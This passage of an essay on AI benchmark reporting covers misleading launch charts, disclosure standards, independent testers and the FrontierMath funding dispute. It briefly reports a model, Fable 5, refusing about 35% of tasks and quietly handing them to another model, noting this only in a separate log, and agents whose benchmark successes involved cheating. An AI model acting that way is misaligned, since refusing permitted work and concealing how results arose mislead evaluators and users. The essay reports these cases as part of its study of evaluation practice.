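xAI did disclose its method. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) attaches the label "cons@64" to the 93.3%. The next sentences give Grok 3's 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench without saying whether the same 64 attempts lie behind them. A reader has no way to tell from the text. The disclosure also doesn't help with the chart, since a label on Grok's score can't supply the score that o3-mini would have got.

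### Leaving out the cost

The 64 attempts would be less of a problem if the chart had shown their cost. Suppose an old model scores 70% at $1 per problem and a new one scores 75% at $30. A chart of only the two scores makes the new model look better. But if the old model could also reach 75% with 30 attempts and a majority vote, the gain comes only from spending more. Readers need to see either the price or the old model's score at the same budget.

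The developer can plot the score against the cost per problem, with one dot for each setting, to show whether a new model is better. It clearly is if its dots lie above the old model's at the same cost. If they only extend further to the right, the higher score comes from spending more per problem.

Developers mention token use when it has fallen. OpenAI's GPT-5 post claims that the model performs better than o3 while producing 50 to 80% fewer output tokens. This comparison would be just as useful if token use had risen.

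### Which results appear

The remaining ways to exaggerate an improvement involve accurate bars and a selective choice of what to draw.

A graph can exaggerate an improvement by leaving out intermediate results. Suppose the best published scores on a benchmark over a year were 40%, 48%, 55%, 63% and 70%. A graph with only the first and last scores shows a sudden jump of 30 points, although the newest model added 7. Marcus criticized the o3 graphs for this kind of omission.

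A graph can make an improvement look larger by using a weak baseline. GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified was 44.1 points above GPT-4o and 5.8 above o3, the two older models on the livestream chart. It was only 0.4 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which PC Gamer lists at 74.5%, and that lead disappeared when OpenAI later ran GPT-5 on all 500 problems. A company's previous model is a fair baseline for measuring how much the company has improved, but the comparison can't show whether the new model is the best one to buy.

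A chart can exaggerate an improvement by showing only the benchmarks that went up. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and luck moves each model's scores by about 2 points (one standard deviation). If the developer runs ten benchmarks, about five will go up, by an average of about 2.3 points, and a chart of those five will look like modest progress on every test. This bias is similar to the one from reporting the best of several runs, but repeating the runs on those five benchmarks and publishing the new scores would remove it. A developer can also commit to reporting the same benchmarks at every launch and explain any that it drops.

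Companies sometimes publish benchmark results in which a competitor beats them. xAI's table for Grok 3 without reasoning includes SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, on which Google's Gemini 2.0 beat it by 44.3% to 43.6%. In the August 2026 table for Grok 4.6, a competitor has the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), a post on a small blog. According to a footnote, xAI used the best self-reported or publicly available score for each rival model, which is generous to the rivals.

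### The case for simple charts

A launch chart has to make sense to someone who sees it for a few seconds in a video. If it included six effort levels, error bars, costs and every rival's model, most viewers would learn nothing from it. A company is also entitled to put its strongest result first, and a reader who wants the details can read the system card.

Simplicity is a good reason to leave things out of a chart, but a poor defence of the worst charts. xAI's chart would have been simpler if it had shown Grok 3's 77.3% beside o3-mini's 86.6%, and OpenAI's bars would have been just as simple at the correct height. Simplicity does justify showing three models instead of ten, as long as one of the three is the strongest rival and the chart links to a fuller table.

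A fair chart doesn't have to be crowded. It should have:

- bars that start at zero and match their numbers, or dots with a clearly marked cut in the axis;
- the score printed next to each bar or dot;
- one rule for counting attempts, printed on the chart;
- the strongest competitor, and any results between the old model and the new one;
- the cost per problem wherever the models' budgets differ widely;
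- the number of problems and a margin of error, so that readers can recognise a narrow lead as a possible tie;
- both error rates, when the claim is that errors have fallen by some percentage;
- at least one benchmark on which the model did not improve or a rival did better, if there is one.

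## What a complete disclosure contains

A fair chart has room for only a few of the conditions behind a score, so the developer needs to put the rest in a second document linked from the chart. The table below lists the fields that belong in that document. A field is essential if readers can't tell what the score means without it. The other fields let outsiders check the score or learn more from it.

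| Field | What to publish | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid, any tie to the developer | Yes |
| Model version | Dated snapshot, provider, safeguards on or off, date of the run | Yes |
| Benchmark version | Release and problem set, number of problems attempted, any left out | Yes |
| Harness and prompts | Name and version, tools, memory, limits | Yes; the full code and prompts help |
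| Reasoning effort | The setting behind each score, and other settings tried | Yes |
| Attempts and budget | Attempts per problem, counting rule, caps on time or spending | Yes |
| Grading | Program, person or model; treatment of refusals and errors | Yes |
| Exposure in training | Any of the benchmark's problems, or imitations of them, in the training data | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs, and an interval or standard error | Yes |
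| Per-problem results | Outcome and cost of every attempt | Helps |
| Transcripts | The files, or the reason for withholding them | Helps; for agents, the number of successes that involved cheating is essential |
| Rivals' scores | Source and conditions of each | If the chart shows any |
| Cost | Tokens per problem, price | Tokens yes; the price helps |
| Revisions | A dated line for each change | Once a figure changes |

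### Reasons for the fields

A developer gains from a high score on its own model, so readers need to know who ran the test. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. *Every Eval Ever*, a shared format and public database for test results, has a field that records whether each result came from the developer or an independent party.

A model's name doesn't fully identify it, because providers sometimes point an existing name at a newer model without announcing the change. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) points out that two papers that tested "gpt-4o" six months apart may have tested different models. The date of the run helps to identify which model was tested. The provider matters too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that companies may serve the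 same model with different context lengths, or with its numbers stored at lower precision, which can change what the model can do.

A benchmark can also have easier and harder forms. In its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a form in which each question has one correct option. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a form in which the model must pick out every correct option. On that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use the case to argue that developers should flag any departure from a benchmark's usual method. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after its report, but it did name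 the form it used, which later let outsiders work out why the results differed.

A complete disclosure gives the code commit of the harness, the software used to run the benchmark. A commit identifies one exact state of the software, while a label such as "latest" can later be moved to a different release. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their project because a paper and a blog post gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model, and they couldn't decide which to cite. One report had used the official agent software and the other a custom version, and the maintainers had since moved the official version's label to another release. In an older example from *Every Eval Ever*, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another.

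The number of attempts needs care because test software can lose some of them. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes an audit of 50 code repositories for training and testing agents, which found seven patterns in which the code silently drops or alters runs. One is to divide the successes by only the number of runs that finished. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 20 crash and 60 succeed. Its score is 60% if every attempt counts but 75% if the crashes are left out, and a developer whose software leaves them out may not know that the score is inflated.

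If a model does the grading, the developer should name it and state how often it agrees with human graders. Only the developer has the facts about whether the tested model saw the problems during training. If the developer hasn't checked, it can say so, and readers will know not to assume that the model had never seen them.

ISED proposes that almost every evaluation should report a confidence interval. A complete disclosure also includes cost, because a higher score may only reflect more spending. Tokens are a better measure of cost than dollars, as the changing estimates for o3's runs showed.

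Readers need per-problem results and transcripts mainly to check a score. They can understand "76%, the mean of three attempts" without either. Scores for agents are an exception, because they can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that keeps its transcripts private can still publish the number of successes that involved cheating.

For the invented model that scored 76%, the essential fields fit in about 100 words:

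> Our staff ran the test on 20 August 2026, on the 14 August snapshot with production safeguards on. The model attempted all 100 problems of version 2.1 three times each in our harness, version 3.4, at high effort, with a code interpreter and no internet. A program compared the answers with the key and counted timeouts as wrong. The mean score was 76%, with a standard error of 3.6 points for problems of this kind. The model used an average of 41,000 tokens per attempt. We trained it on the benchmark's 400 practice problems and haven't checked for exposure to the rest.

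### Five proposed standards

Several groups have published their own lists of what to disclose. The most detailed is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist has 28 criteria, but normally no more than 23 apply to one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

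NIST published its draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and apparently hasn't issued a final version. CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote the draft, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The International Network based its July 2026 guidance partly on the draft.

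| Standard | Written for | Logs | Interpretation of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers reporting chemical and biological tests | One example question and answer | Conclusions, and the results that would have changed them |
| NIST draft | Anyone running automated benchmarks, including agent tests | Suggests releasing transcripts | A section on analysis and reporting |
| International Network | Outside testers; agent tests excluded | Keep full logs | Out of scope |
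| ISED | All evaluators | Depends on the audience | Intervals and known limits |
| *Every Eval Ever* | Anyone with a result, old or new | Optional companion file | Only how to read the metric, such as whether lower is better |

The largest disagreement is over logs. The International Network wants testers to retain model inputs, outputs and the grader's own logs, along with the code commit and settings, but doesn't ask them to publish any of it. NIST's draft does suggest release. The difference is partly due to the intended readers. An outside tester may hold a client's confidential material, while a developer that tests its own model on public problems has less reason to withhold its logs.

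The standards also treat missing information differently. *Every Eval Ever* accepts partial records, because a strict form would exclude most existing results. Nobody can alter an accepted record, and corrections appear as separate entries, so both LLaMA scores stay visible. STREAM sets two levels for each criterion, a minimum and full credit, which outsiders can use to grade a report. Accepting partial records suits a library of old results, while STREAM's approach suits a launch, where the people writing the report have the missing information or can ask a colleague for it.

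For dangerous subjects, STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) recommends that the developer leave sensitive details out of its report, show them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. ISED proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted institutions and for the developer. STREAM's approach gives the public more, because readers learn that someone outside the company has seen the omitted details.

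Parts of STREAM don't apply to an ordinary launch chart. A developer that claims its model can't help build a weapon should state what result would have changed that conclusion, but a developer reporting a coding score doesn't need to. STREAM's section on comparisons with human performance is more widely useful. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six chemical and biological tests. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Readers couldn't have learned this from Google's own chart of Gemini models.

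STREAM's checklist has no line for the cost of a run or the model's exposure to the test during training. The International Network discusses cost as something for testers to control but doesn't ask them to report it. Both gaps matter more for capability claims, which customers use to choose a product, than for safety claims.

### How much testers disclose now

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest count of missing information, covering 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule. The researchers also built a website that shows test results with warnings about what is missing, using data from the *Every Eval Ever* database and other catalogues.

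At least one basic field was blank in 96.5% of these combinations. For ordinary tests, the only basic fields are the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of the output. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the length limit from 95.6%. For agent tests, the fields for the test plan and its limits were always blank.

The researchers also found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. On average, the developers' entries had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties' entries.

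98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Of the pairs with results from several parties, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5%. A narrower count covered 181 groups of results in which different organisations had used the same metric, and 94 of those groups (51.9%) exceeded the threshold. The two rates differ so much because they count different things, and neither measures how often others fail to reproduce a developer's score. The threshold also does not account for chance, so some of the disagreements may be ordinary variation between runs.

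The audit measures what reached a database. Contributors copy some entries from papers and leaderboards, so a blank may mean that the developer never stated the setting or that nobody copied it from a footnote. The rate of exactly 100% for two agent fields suggests that the form may be partly responsible for the blanks. Reuel and colleagues accept that their findings describe the public record, not the quality of the tests.

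The two basic fields also don't suit current models well. Some reasoning models don't let customers set a temperature, and reasoning effort, which can change a score by tens of points, isn't a required field. A developer could disclose everything that matters about such a run and still count towards the 96.5%, while another could fill in both fields without saying which harness it used.

The 98.2% figure needs similar care. The corpus has 5,816 models, including many that few people have reason to retest, so the figure doesn't show how often more than one source reports a leading model's headline score. The paper also has inconsistencies of the kind it criticises. Its abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, but its main text gives 101,955 and 12.

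Reed and colleagues examined far fewer cases more closely. They compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, which didn't exist when the companies wrote the reports. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company met the criterion at least partly for some test, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. No company met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing in full how it got the best performance from the model, and stating what would have disproved its conclusions.

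| Report | Most criteria met, at least partly, for any one test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The companies could have improved their reports considerably by copying each other. For the virology test, Google published labelled confidence intervals but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published the human scores without labelled confidence intervals. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored each report separately, then all three settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. But all three had helped write STREAM, and they scored only one report per company, from spring 2025, and chose companies that already disclosed more than most. Model reports may have improved since.

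Academic papers also have gaps in disclosure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve papers that introduced benchmarks, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five areas of disclosure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent benchmark papers gave the cost of running the models. The scores come from one person's single reading, and some were judgment calls. For example, the SWE-bench paper got zero for its harness, although it tested models directly and had no agent harness to describe.

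In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. They found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Precedents from computer benchmarks

Computer makers once advertised speeds measured under conditions they chose themselves. Two industry bodies founded in 1988, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) and the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), introduced shared tests with compulsory disclosure. A newer consortium, MLCommons, runs MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware trains and runs AI models.

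| Benchmark | What the company must publish | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| TPC database tests | A "full disclosure report" with the configuration, settings and itemised price of the system | For the main tests, a certified auditor before publication; rivals then have 60 days to challenge |
| SPEC CPU | The hardware, compiler and settings, and the time of each run of each program | A committee of members, many of them competitors |
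| MLPerf | Code, a description of the system, and logs | The other companies taking part, before publication |

The TPC requires every score to be published with the system's price and a date by which customers can buy it, usually within about six months. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have advertised o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 only if it had planned to sell that version.

SPEC addresses the argument over tuned settings by using two scores. For the "base" score, the tester must use the same compiler settings for all programs written in the same language. For the optional "peak" score, the tester may tune the settings for each program. ARC Prize's two harnesses are a similar compromise.

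In 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,000 published results for Intel processors as non-compliant because Intel's compiler contained an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of one test program. This is close to training a model on the test. SPEC could trace the affected results because its rules require each result page to name the compiler and its version.

The company that wants the score pays for the test, the paperwork and any auditor. Oracle's record result on the TPC-C database test in December 2010 used a system priced at about $30 million, so the report was a small part of the total cost. Few companies publish TPC-C results any more, probably in part because of the expense. An AI benchmark with equally heavy requirements might lose participants too.

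AI developers would also find some of the rules harder to follow. Publishing a transcript can give rivals training material or expose hidden problems, while a database company loses little by publishing its settings. MLPerf's reviewers get weeks to check results, but AI companies often finish their last tests days before a launch. The enforcement method could be easier to adopt. The TPC and SPEC own their benchmarks and set the terms on which companies may quote the scores. The owner of an AI benchmark could similarly require, in its licence, that anyone who advertises a score publish the essential fields with it.

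### The list applied to GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's post on Astra is better documented than most launch results, which makes it a useful test of the list.

| Field | What the post contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | ARC Prize; nothing on who paid for the runs | Partly |
| Model version | "GPT-6 Astra", without a snapshot or test date | Partly |
| Benchmark version | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set; the number of games (55) is in a separate paper | Partly |
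| Harness and prompts | Two labelled harnesses and a public code repository | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | All six levels | Yes |
| Attempts and budget | Nothing; the single-run rule is in the testing policy | Partly |
| Grading | The human baseline and its purpose; the formula is in the paper | Yes |
| Exposure in training | Nothing | No |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | No |
| Per-problem results | A plot with one dot for each level that Astra completed at maximum effort | Partly |
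| Transcripts | Excerpts from Astra's notes and descriptions of its tools | Partly |
| Rivals' scores | None shown | Doesn't apply |
| Cost | Dollars for every run; tokens only as a percentage saving | Partly |
| Revisions | None listed | Doesn't apply |

ARC Prize could fill most of the gaps with one line giving the model snapshot, the date, the 55 games, the number of runs and the tokens used. It could also explain there why the runs went over its published spending limit.

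The statement on training has to come from OpenAI, and it could specify whether Astra trained on the 25 public games or on invented games in the same style. ARC Prize published what OpenAI told it about o3's training in 2024, so there is a precedent for asking. The answer would affect how much readers can infer from the 99.9% result about Astra's performance on new tasks.

ARC Prize could also have calculated a margin of error from the spread of the 55 game scores it already had, without paying for another run. This would help readers judge whether chance could explain Astra's odd result in the Standard harness, where it did better with no reasoning than at low effort.

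The post's cost reporting is better than most because it includes a human comparison. Participants earned $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses. Averaged over 55 games, Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 per game, and its best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $342. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity a player's brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game and calls this a closer comparison, but the wage is the relevant figure for anyone deciding whether to hire a person or use a model.

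The post includes neither a temperature nor an output limit. If somebody copied the result into the database behind Evaluation Cards from the post alone, it would be among the 96.5%, even though readers can learn far more about this run than about most.

### Cost, speed and unread paperwork

Most of the essential fields take almost no effort to report, because a tester has to choose the settings before running the test and the software usually records them. *Every Eval Ever* has converters that automatically turn the logs of three widely used harnesses into its format. Repeated runs are expensive, though. A second set of Astra's twelve semi-private runs would have cost about $359,000 at retail prices. A sensible rule would therefore require testers to report the number of runs and whatever interval that number supports, but not to do more runs.

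Cost also explains some of the omissions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that running a large agent benchmark in full costs thousands of dollars per model, so researchers often test a subset. They consider this reasonable if the paper discloses it. Disclosing it, for example by writing "we tested 300 of 2,294 problems, chosen at random", doesn't add to the cost.

A better objection is that full disclosure takes time. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, with many teams contributing, and argue that a fixed list saves time because nobody has to debate what to include. This is plausible, but they don't measure the time saved. A developer short of time could publish the essential fields at launch and the per-problem results a few weeks later, on a date it names in the launch post. The essential fields need to be published at launch because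 most people who will ever see the score see it in the first few days.

Most readers will never open the full disclosure. Policy staff told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that they had little time to piece together technical details, so the researchers created a plain-language summary. Instead of the list of missing settings that a technical reader sees, it has a sentence explaining that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. Participants liked the summary, but a handful of interviews can't show whether people would use it to make decisions.

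A disclosure can be useful even if few people read it. Outsiders could recalculate GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified because OpenAI had listed the omitted problems in a footnote, and a single journalist found the changes to Astra's launch table. Journalists and researchers can pass on what they find to people who saw only the chart.

Vague entries are harder to handle than blank ones. If a developer wrote "standard settings" in the harness field, a program that counts completed fields would probably accept it. ISED warns that overly rigid standards encourage this kind of gaming. Reed and colleagues avoided the problem by checking each report against a written rubric, but that takes several people per report, and companies now release models faster than a small group could read the reports.

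## Independent testers and legal duties

When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI ran the model on the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different test settings but can't say which ones, because organisations that report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. Explaining the gap would have required better disclosure by Anthropic.

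Outside testing can't replace publication, but it has two advantages over it. The tester can use problems the developer has never seen, and it doesn't profit from a high score. Both advantages depend on who owns the problems and who pays for the work, which readers seldom know.

### Who holds the problems and who runs the model

ARC Prize, Epoch AI and NIST have each set up outside testing differently. NIST's programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), began in July 2026.

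| | ARC Prize | Epoch AI (FrontierMath) | NIST (AITE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hidden problems | ARC Prize | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most of them | NIST, which receives them from outside data providers |
| Who runs the model | ARC Prize, through the developer's API | Epoch AI, through an API | NIST, in a closed test environment |
| What becomes public | Scores and costs, with outputs and task scores for public problems | Scores with standard errors, and transcripts for public problems | Dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty |

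ARC Prize certifies scores under the name ARC Prize Verified. To qualify, a commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that many customers is under pressure to build something that works outside the test. Everyone else can post results on a community leaderboard, which ARC Prize reviews lightly and doesn't normally verify. It occasionally picks an outstanding open-source entry from the leaderboard to verify. The entrant supplies a notebook that starts with one click and finishes within 12 hours, and ARC Prize audits the code to make sure it won't leak the hidden tasks. The public and hidden scores must then be within 3 points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, or 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

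ARC Prize promises to publish results within 30 days, but for an unreleased model the 30 days start when the developer releases it. If a developer disliked its score and dropped that version, the policy would set no deadline for publishing the result. ARC Prize tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool, which should limit how often this happens. It could remove the remaining doubt by publishing how many unreleased models it has tested.

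NIST avoids this problem by posting results for every submitted system along with the name of the organisation that submitted it, according to its *AITE Overview*. But participation is voluntary, and the programme is still very small, having launched with three tests and results from a single model (NIST, 2026). The tests cover control of quantum dots (641 trials), curation of human genetic variants (10,000) and recognition of public-safety events in images (3,000). NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data. For now, AITE can't confirm or refute the coding and mathematics scores in a launch chart.

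Outside testers also depend on the developer's cooperation. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a policy that let it keep traffic to its newest models for 30 days to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. ARC Prize requires providers to keep no data, so it declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic changed its approach to retention when it launched Fable 5.1. ARC Prize has since published scores for Fable 5.2. Anthropic had a plausible security reason for the policy, but its terms of service blocked an independent check of its own model.

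Testers who did get access to Fable 5 could have credited it with another model's work if they read only its responses. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of tasks and handed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. It recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in its response. The evaluators noticed, and compared Fable 5 with other models both on the tasks it had finished alone and on those both models had worked on.

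Retesting a model can verify its score but can't show what was in its training data. ARC Prize measured o3's scores of 75.7% and 87.5% itself, and people still argued about the results because only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 raises a similar question. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The two tests may measure different skills, but Anthropic hasn't explained the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

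### The FrontierMath funding

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI.

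The following month, an Epoch AI contractor complained in a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch AI hadn't actively told the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark about OpenAI's funding. According to the post, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would have the questions and answers. The more than 60 contributors had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss problems by email or write them up in shared online editors, to prevent leaks.

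Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had stopped Epoch AI from disclosing the funder, or the funder's access to the data, until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
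- It has the statements and solutions of all but 50. For those 50 it gets only the statements.
- Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

The 50 held-out problems were meant to allow an independent check, but they weren't ready when OpenAI announced its score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit in January that the team was still developing the set. He believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had run its own test.

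Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, though only verbally. Several commenters wanted that in writing. Others made the better objection that a promise not to train doesn't stop a company from using the problems to choose between experimental models. If OpenAI tested fifty variants on FrontierMath and kept the changes that raised the score, the benchmark would have shaped the model without entering the training data. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI did this. Meyer (2025) reports in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Gary Marcus demanded that the company disclose any direct or indirect use of the problems. OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about whether it had trained on them.

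A held-out set can reveal such an advantage only if the advantage is large. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems that OpenAI can see in full. The standard error of the difference between that score and the score on the other 50 problems is about 6.7 percentage points, so the score on those 50 would have to be around 12% to give strong evidence of an advantage.

### What happened to the 25%

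Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported for the news site TechRepublic. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference from OpenAI's figure. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing per problem, or tested different problems, since its set had 180 and Epoch AI's later set had 290. Crouse adds that the model itself may have changed, and OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it had.

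The change of problems probably can't account for the whole drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means that o3 solved about 45. If the later set of 290 kept all the old problems except the ten that Epoch AI made public, and the December o3 had solved all ten of those, it would still have solved about 35 of the rest. It would then score 12% on the later set even if it failed every new problem. Less extreme assumptions give an expected score well above 12%, so the model or the conditions of the run must explain much of the gap.

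OpenAI's December announcement included two scores for o3, one above 25% and the other at or below 10%. Epoch AI's result agrees with the lower score, so it is no evidence that OpenAI invented the higher one. But somebody who bought access to o3 expecting the higher score would have got less than half of that performance. People remembered the higher score, and OpenAI didn't explain what extra computing or tools had produced it.

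Epoch AI changed some of its practices afterwards. It promised to disclose industry funding and data access to contributors and the public from the outset. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, but 20 of its 50 problems are a private holdout, according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which covers a later collection of unsolved problems, offers anyone paid access to the programs that check solutions and commits to giving no company exclusive access.

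The larger holdout makes it easier to interpret GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. Epoch AI removed seven Tier 4 problems when it corrected the benchmark in June 2026, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems should remain, and Astra would have solved at least 12 of them. If OpenAI really had no access to the held-out problems, its access to the others can't explain much of the score.

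### Testers that take money from AI companies

ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs when it launched its Verified programme. The money was for developing ARC-AGI-3, on which it now compares AI labs' models. ARC Prize states several safeguards:

- It names all its donors publicly, and discloses gifts of computing and API credits.
- Sponsors get no privileged access to hidden tasks and no influence over methods.
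- It doesn't edit, withhold or delay results at a sponsor's request.
- Staff and board members with shares in a lab, an advisory role or a job offer there take no part in decisions about testing it.
- Three academics review its methods.

These rules are sensible, but outsiders can check only some of them. The donor list is public, while ARC Prize doesn't promise to publish the staff interests that lead to a recusal. The academic panel was supposed to audit the testing process, but it gives only a high-level review and doesn't look at every result. The panel does include Melanie Mitchell, who had published doubts about what o3's score meant.

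ARC Prize's published results are better evidence of its independence. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored less than 1% on a benchmark that AI labs had helped to fund. The cost of testing could still make ARC Prize dependent on the labs, even if nobody asked for a better score. The Astra runs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at retail prices, and ARC Prize accepts free API credits from the companies it tests. If a lab stopped providing credits, testing its models would become very expensive for a small nonprofit.

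Epoch AI relies mostly on philanthropy. Its *Funders* lists about $48 million in grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving since 2022. Epoch AI has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't list what they paid. OpenAI's entries for 2026 include an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry but no obvious reason to favour one lab's score over another's.

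Epoch AI's 2025 test of xAI's Grok 4 is a good example of how to handle a paying client. xAI paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI disclosed both, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%, or one problem in 48. It also disclosed that eight of the 48 attempts had hit API errors, which generally counted as failures, and that it had used a limit on output length that xAI recommended. Readers who think the errors were unfair to Grok 4 can calculate that success on all eight would have raised its score to only about 19%.

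### Attestation

Sometimes neither the developer nor the tester can publish the details, because the problems are dangerous or must stay hidden. The usual proposal for these cases is attestation, in which an outside body examines the withheld material and publishes a statement vouching for what it saw. The outside body doesn't necessarily rerun the test, so attestation takes less work than verification but provides weaker evidence.

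McCaslin and colleagues, who recommend it for chemical and biological tests, mark the items in their checklist that are most likely to need it, and let developers use it for others where publication would harm the public. A useful statement for an invented laboratory-skills test might read:

> We read all 240 questions and the grading rubric. We chose 50 transcripts at random from the developer's complete logs and agreed with the grade on 48. We believe publishing the questions would help someone trying to make a pathogen. The developer paid for our time and checked this statement for confidential details, but could not change our conclusions.

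A reader learns from this that the test exists, is the size the developer claimed and was mostly graded correctly. An attestation could also have settled the main factual questions in the FrontierMath affair. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could have stated whether the company trained on the problems and how many times it tested experimental models on them.

But a reader still can't recount the score or notice a mistake that the outside body missed. The statement also covers only what the body saw. If a developer runs a test five times and hands over only the logs of the best run, an honest body may vouch for a misleading result. The invented statement mentions complete logs for this reason, but the body still needs some way to confirm that they are complete.

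The wording of an attestation also matters, because "independent experts reviewed our evaluations" could mean that they spent a week with the raw data or an hour with a slide deck. Readers need to know what the body examined, who paid and who could veto the text. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol met this standard unusually well, since METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post. When the problems are public, there is little reason to accept an attestation, because the developer can publish the results for anyone to check.

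### What AI safety laws require

The main AI laws deal with tests for serious danger and impose few duties on ordinary capability claims.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Duties about safety tests | Duties about capability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025; the European Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 | Report evaluations and risks to the EU's AI Office | Keep evaluation results on file for the AI Office |
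| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | None specific |
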